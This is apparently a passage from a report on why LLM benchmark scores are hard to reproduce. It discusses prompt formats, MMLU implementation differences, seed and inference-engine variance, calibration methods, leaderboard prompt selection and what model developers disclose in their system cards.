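The evaluator randomly assigns the questions to 20 prompts, and both models answer each question with the same prompt. On the first prompt's 100 questions, only the first model answers 12 correctly and only the second answers 8 correctly, so the first model scores four points higher. The gaps for the 20 prompts average 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.9, which gives a standard error of 4.9/√20 = 1.1 points. With 20 values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.09, so the interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points. Because each prompt has its own questions, the standard deviation already includes variation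 between prompts and between questions.

The first model is better on average over prompts of this kind. The results don't identify the worst prompt, because each prompt's score has a standard error of more than four points. Estimating worst-case accuracy requires more runs per prompt or a method such as PromptEval. Counting item flips means running the same questions with several prompts and repeating one prompt to measure ordinary variation between runs.

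### Three versions of MMLU

When evaluators publish only a benchmark's name and a score, readers can't see differences in how each evaluator ran the benchmark. This led to a dispute in 2023, when the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, listed much lower MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA models than Meta's paper did. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to three different implementations of MMLU.

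The prompts were similar. The original program and Stanford's HELM began with a line naming the subject, while lm-evaluation-harness, which the leaderboard used, omitted that line and added "Choices:" above the options. The scoring differed more. The original program compared the probabilities of the four letters, HELM required the model to generate the right letter, and the harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together.

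| Model | Original (%) | HELM (%) | Harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon 40B beat LLaMA 65B by about four points in the harness but lost by about seven in the original program and HELM. Those two programs agreed to within 2.4 points on all eight models tested, so the harness's scoring of full answers probably caused most of the gap, although the comparison did not separate the effect of scoring from that of prompt wording. A user in the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* also blamed a tokenization fault in the harness for lowering LLaMA models' scores by about five points. Volunteers then rewrote the harness's version of MMLU to match the original.

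### What current standards settle

Published scores for other benchmarks were also hard to compare. Gu and colleagues found results for Llama 2 13B on ARC-Challenge ranging from 48.8% to 67.6%. Their standard, OLMES, removes most of the choices behind such differences, but it covers only multiple-choice tests and concentrates on base models. According to EleutherAI's documentation, its lm-evaluation-harness covers far more but leaves most of the choices to the user.

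| Part of the evaluation | OLMES | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | One exact format per benchmark | The task's own format |
| Demonstrations | Five hand-picked examples with balanced labels | Number set by the task or the user |
| Chat template | Outside the standard | Off by default |
| System prompt | Outside the standard | None by default |
| Demonstrations as chat turns | Outside the standard | On by default once the template is on |
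| Multiple-choice scoring | Letters and full texts, with the higher score counting | Set by the task |
| Extraction from generated text | Outside the standard | Set by the task |

OLMES scores models on both answer letters and full answer texts, and keeps the higher result. It uses both because weak models cannot yet answer with letters. During the training of one 7B model, lettered MMLU questions gave chance-level scores until about 400 billion tokens, while scores on full answer texts were already improving. Strong models need the letters to score well, as with Llama 3 70B, which scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with full texts. Keeping the higher result slightly favours models whose two scores are close, because chance can then decide which score is higher.

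Users testing an instruction-tuned model can easily overlook that the harness sends plain text unless they turn on the chat template. Turning it on also removes the space that otherwise separates the prompt from the answer. Another setting can start the assistant's turn with words such as "The answer is". The harness can score answer options by probability only through interfaces that accept a finished string, not a list of messages.

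The version number of the evaluation software also matters. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) list the corrections made in version 0.4.12 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, released in May. In earlier versions, chat templates put the demonstrations' answers for MMLU-Pro into the user's turn, a faulty rule deleted bracketed text from GPQA answers, and some combinations of thinking mode and scoring method failed without an error message. In the notes for version 0.4.7, they had already warned that a change to the spacing under chat templates made results incompatible with older ones.

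EleutherAI's *Migration Guide* describes a feature of version 0.5 that lets users switch a task between four prompt types from the command line: lettered options, full answer texts, free generation and step-by-step reasoning. This makes it easy to try several types, but they cannot replace a sample of equivalent formats because they require different kinds of answer.

### Repeated runs and hardware

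Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how far mathematics scores move when the model stays the same. They tested nine open models with 1.5B or 7B parameters. Across 20 runs that differed only in their random seed, scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and by up to 13 on an AMC test with 40. (The paper's text calls such figures standard deviations, but its main results include none above nine points on AIME 2024, so they are more likely ranges.)

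Averaging ten runs made the scores much steadier. If single runs have a standard deviation of five points, the average of ten has a standard error of 1.6 points. But every run uses the same 30 problems, which are a small sample of mathematics.

Changing the sampling temperature changed some scores by up to 15 points. Across five computing clusters, one model's AIME score varied by up to eight points and another's by six. With ten runs per cluster, chance alone would produce a gap of about four points between the best and worst clusters, so the hardware effect is probably smaller than these gaps. Switching between two evaluation programs left one model's score the same and changed another's by 4.5 points, but with three runs each, that difference could be noise.

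Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did best with their own chat template plus an instruction for mathematics, and worse with no template. Westerhoff and colleagues found the opposite in their first test, but they limited each reply to 50 tokens, while Hochlehnert and colleagues normally allowed 32,768. A template seems to help most when the model has enough tokens to reason.

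From these experiments they draw six recommendations:

- Publish the software environment as a container, a packaged copy that others can run.
- Use at least ten seeds on small benchmarks, and report the mean and standard deviation.
- Tune the sampling settings for each model, then keep them the same across tasks.
- Allow long replies, and use the chat template with instruction-tuned models.
- Extract answers with software that recognises equivalent expressions.
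- Release the code, prompts and outputs.

As with prompts, the tuning should use questions outside the test set.

Some published gains disappeared when the models were rerun under a stricter protocol. The reported gains for the Open-RS models were 10% to 15%, but in the rerun Open-RS1 averaged 28.9% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for its starting model. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, reached 37.0% and also improved on other benchmarks, so a stricter evaluation can still detect a real gain.

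### Inference software

Even a published prompt can change before it reaches the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models with 4B to 30B parameters on six inference engines, the programs that load a model's weights and compute its output. They used greedy decoding and the same weights, hardware and chat templates throughout.

On GSM8K, the score of a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 ranged from 61.9% to 78.5% depending on the inference engine. Llama 3.1 8B's scores varied by ten points, and those of three Qwen3 models by less than half a point. Both of the lowest scores came from Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer, and two hidden default settings explained much of the loss.

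First, Ollama added a start token to the prompt even when the researchers had already applied the template and asked for no further changes. Removing it raised GSM8K accuracy by 8.3 points for Llama and 7.4 points for the DeepSeek model. Llama's template already includes a start token, so the prompt presumably contained two. Peng and colleagues had found that a doubled start token barely changed Llama's next-word predictions on short texts, but the GSM8K result shows that it can harm accuracy on long calculations far more.

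Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, but solutions to mathematics problems have to repeat numbers. Switching the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points and Llama's by 1.7.

Other differences come from the way engines order and round their calculations. Changing one such detail at a time moved GPQA scores by up to 3.5 points, or seven of 198 questions, in no consistent direction. In most configurations, 12 runs with different seeds gave identical scores on GSM8K and GPQA, so repeating a run on one engine would not have revealed these differences.

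Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran open models locally, and found code with a specified software environment for only 43% of them. They recommend reporting the engine and its version, the numerical precision, the hardware, and how the template was handled. They also recommend releasing the score for each question so that others can make paired comparisons.

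### Methods that reduce sensitivity

An evaluator can try to reduce prompt sensitivity instead of measuring it. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several methods of doing this in *When Punctuation Matters*, using eight open models with 1.5B to 9B parameters and 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They measured the spread in scores over ten formats, with two demonstrations in each prompt.

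Batch calibration corrects a model's preference for certain labels. For a question x, it picks the label y with the highest value of

log P(y | x) − average of log P(y | x′) over all questions x′ in the batch

This method resembles contextual calibration but estimates the preference from real questions instead of an empty one. It raised average accuracy for all eight models, significantly reduced the spread for six, and needed almost no extra computation.

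Batch calibration, like Lu and colleagues' method for ordering demonstrations, suits tasks in which the labels are about equally common. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label account for 90% of each task, batch calibration's performance dropped more than any other method's and fell below that of ordinary prompting.

A template ensemble runs each question in several formats and averages the label probabilities. It reduced the spread for four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could pull down the average. It also requires a separate model run for each format of each question. Fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy considerably but reduced the spread for only one model.

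GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, both from 2025, were much steadier on a subset of ten tasks. The ensemble for these models took a majority vote over their answers, which does not require access to probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Spread (points) | Accuracy with vote (%) | Spread with vote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 3.2 | 62.5 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 4.5 | 74.2 | 2.8 |
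| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 16.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5 | 19.0 | not tested | not tested |

The two large models still had spreads as large as eight to ten points on single tasks. If one question in ten were equally likely to be answered right or wrong, chance would account for about 1.5 points of the average spreads.

Seleznyov and colleagues also recommend scoring with option probabilities instead of generated answers where possible. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats averaged 1.5 points with probabilities and 16 with generated text. Hua and colleagues had found less variation with generated text for the same model, but they used a judge to score it, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match and included demonstrations in their prompts, which make a label the natural next token. These results suggest testing the scoring method on the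 actual prompts rather than assuming that one method is always more stable.

A score obtained with calibration, voting or a search for demonstrations measures the whole system, which includes that method as well as the model. To compare the models themselves, an evaluation can average each model's scores over several prompts, which leaves the models as users will find them.

### Choosing one's own prompt on a leaderboard

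Embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, often take a short instruction too, and the MTEB leaderboard lets developers supply their own. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested how much the choice of instruction affects scores, using six small models, 11 datasets and about 40 plausible instructions per dataset.

With the default instructions, bge-large ranked fifth of the six models. It rose to third when it was given its best instruction for each dataset and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six, including the one that had ranked last, could come first if it was given its best instructions and the others their worst. No single contributor to the leaderboard can choose the instructions for every model, but someone writing a paper that compares a new model with older ones can.

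Most of the models' published scores were above the median for their instructions, though some default prompts made the BGE models look worse than they usually were. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call the selective reporting of a favourable prompt "prompt hacking", and point out that it need not be deliberate, since a developer may publish whichever prompt worked best during development.

Some of the simulated gain is luck, because the simulation selects instructions by their test scores. Leaderboard operators could prevent this selection by using the same set of instructions for every model, or by drawing the instructions after developers submit their models. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend testing several prompts and reporting how the scores vary.

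### What developers and outside evaluators disclose

Publishing every raw prompt and prediction from an evaluation is practical, as Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) did. It also criticised model developers for reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompting, citing Google's comparison for Gemini Ultra as an example.

Developers disclose some of the settings in the system cards they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives the reasoning effort at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business. Anthropic corrected that setting from "max" to "high" two days after publication, so anyone who tried to reproduce the result before then would have used the wrong setting.

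The system prompt can also affect safety results. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved how the later Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. A test through the API without those instructions would not measure how the model behaves on claude.ai.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a further problem for outside evaluators of Fable 5. When a safeguard flagged a request in Anthropic's coding tool, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Through the programming interface, flagged requests were refused, and evaluators could either count the refusal as a failure or send the request to the older model. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, and others measured the service as a customer would receive it. Both approaches are reasonable, but their scores mean different things, so a published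 result should state how many answers came from another model.

### Objections about cost and old scores

Running 20 prompts on every question takes 20 times as much computation as running one. Gu and colleagues judged the extra computation not worth it after testing five base models on three benchmarks. They compared the standard OLMES prompt with three variants, one with small format changes, one with three of the five demonstrations replaced, and one with both. For every model and benchmark, the average score over the four versions was within 1.4 points of the standard prompt's score.

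That is a fair defence of a single prompt for tracking base models. But although all four variants kept natural wording and balanced demonstrations, one model's scores still differed by up to 2.8 points between them, enough to reorder close competitors. The argument against extra test runs also assumes that every prompt must run on every question. Dividing the questions among the prompts, as in the worked example, needs no additional runs, though someone still has to write the prompts and read the replies that the software rejects.

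The other objection is that scores from a new protocol can't be compared with years of published scores. An evaluator can keep a comparable score by also running the old prompt with the old software version, and publishing both results. Suppose a model scores 75.0% with the old prompt and averages 72.8% over the new ones. Readers can compare the 75.0% with older results, but they should not subtract 2.2 points from every older model's score, because the same change in prompts can affect each model by a different amount.

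The published ARC-Challenge and MMLU scores show that much of the comparability a new protocol would give up never existed. If an older model's weights are public, anyone can rerun it under the new protocol. But a commercial model that its provider has withdrawn can't be rerun, so newer models can be compared with it only by using the old prompt.
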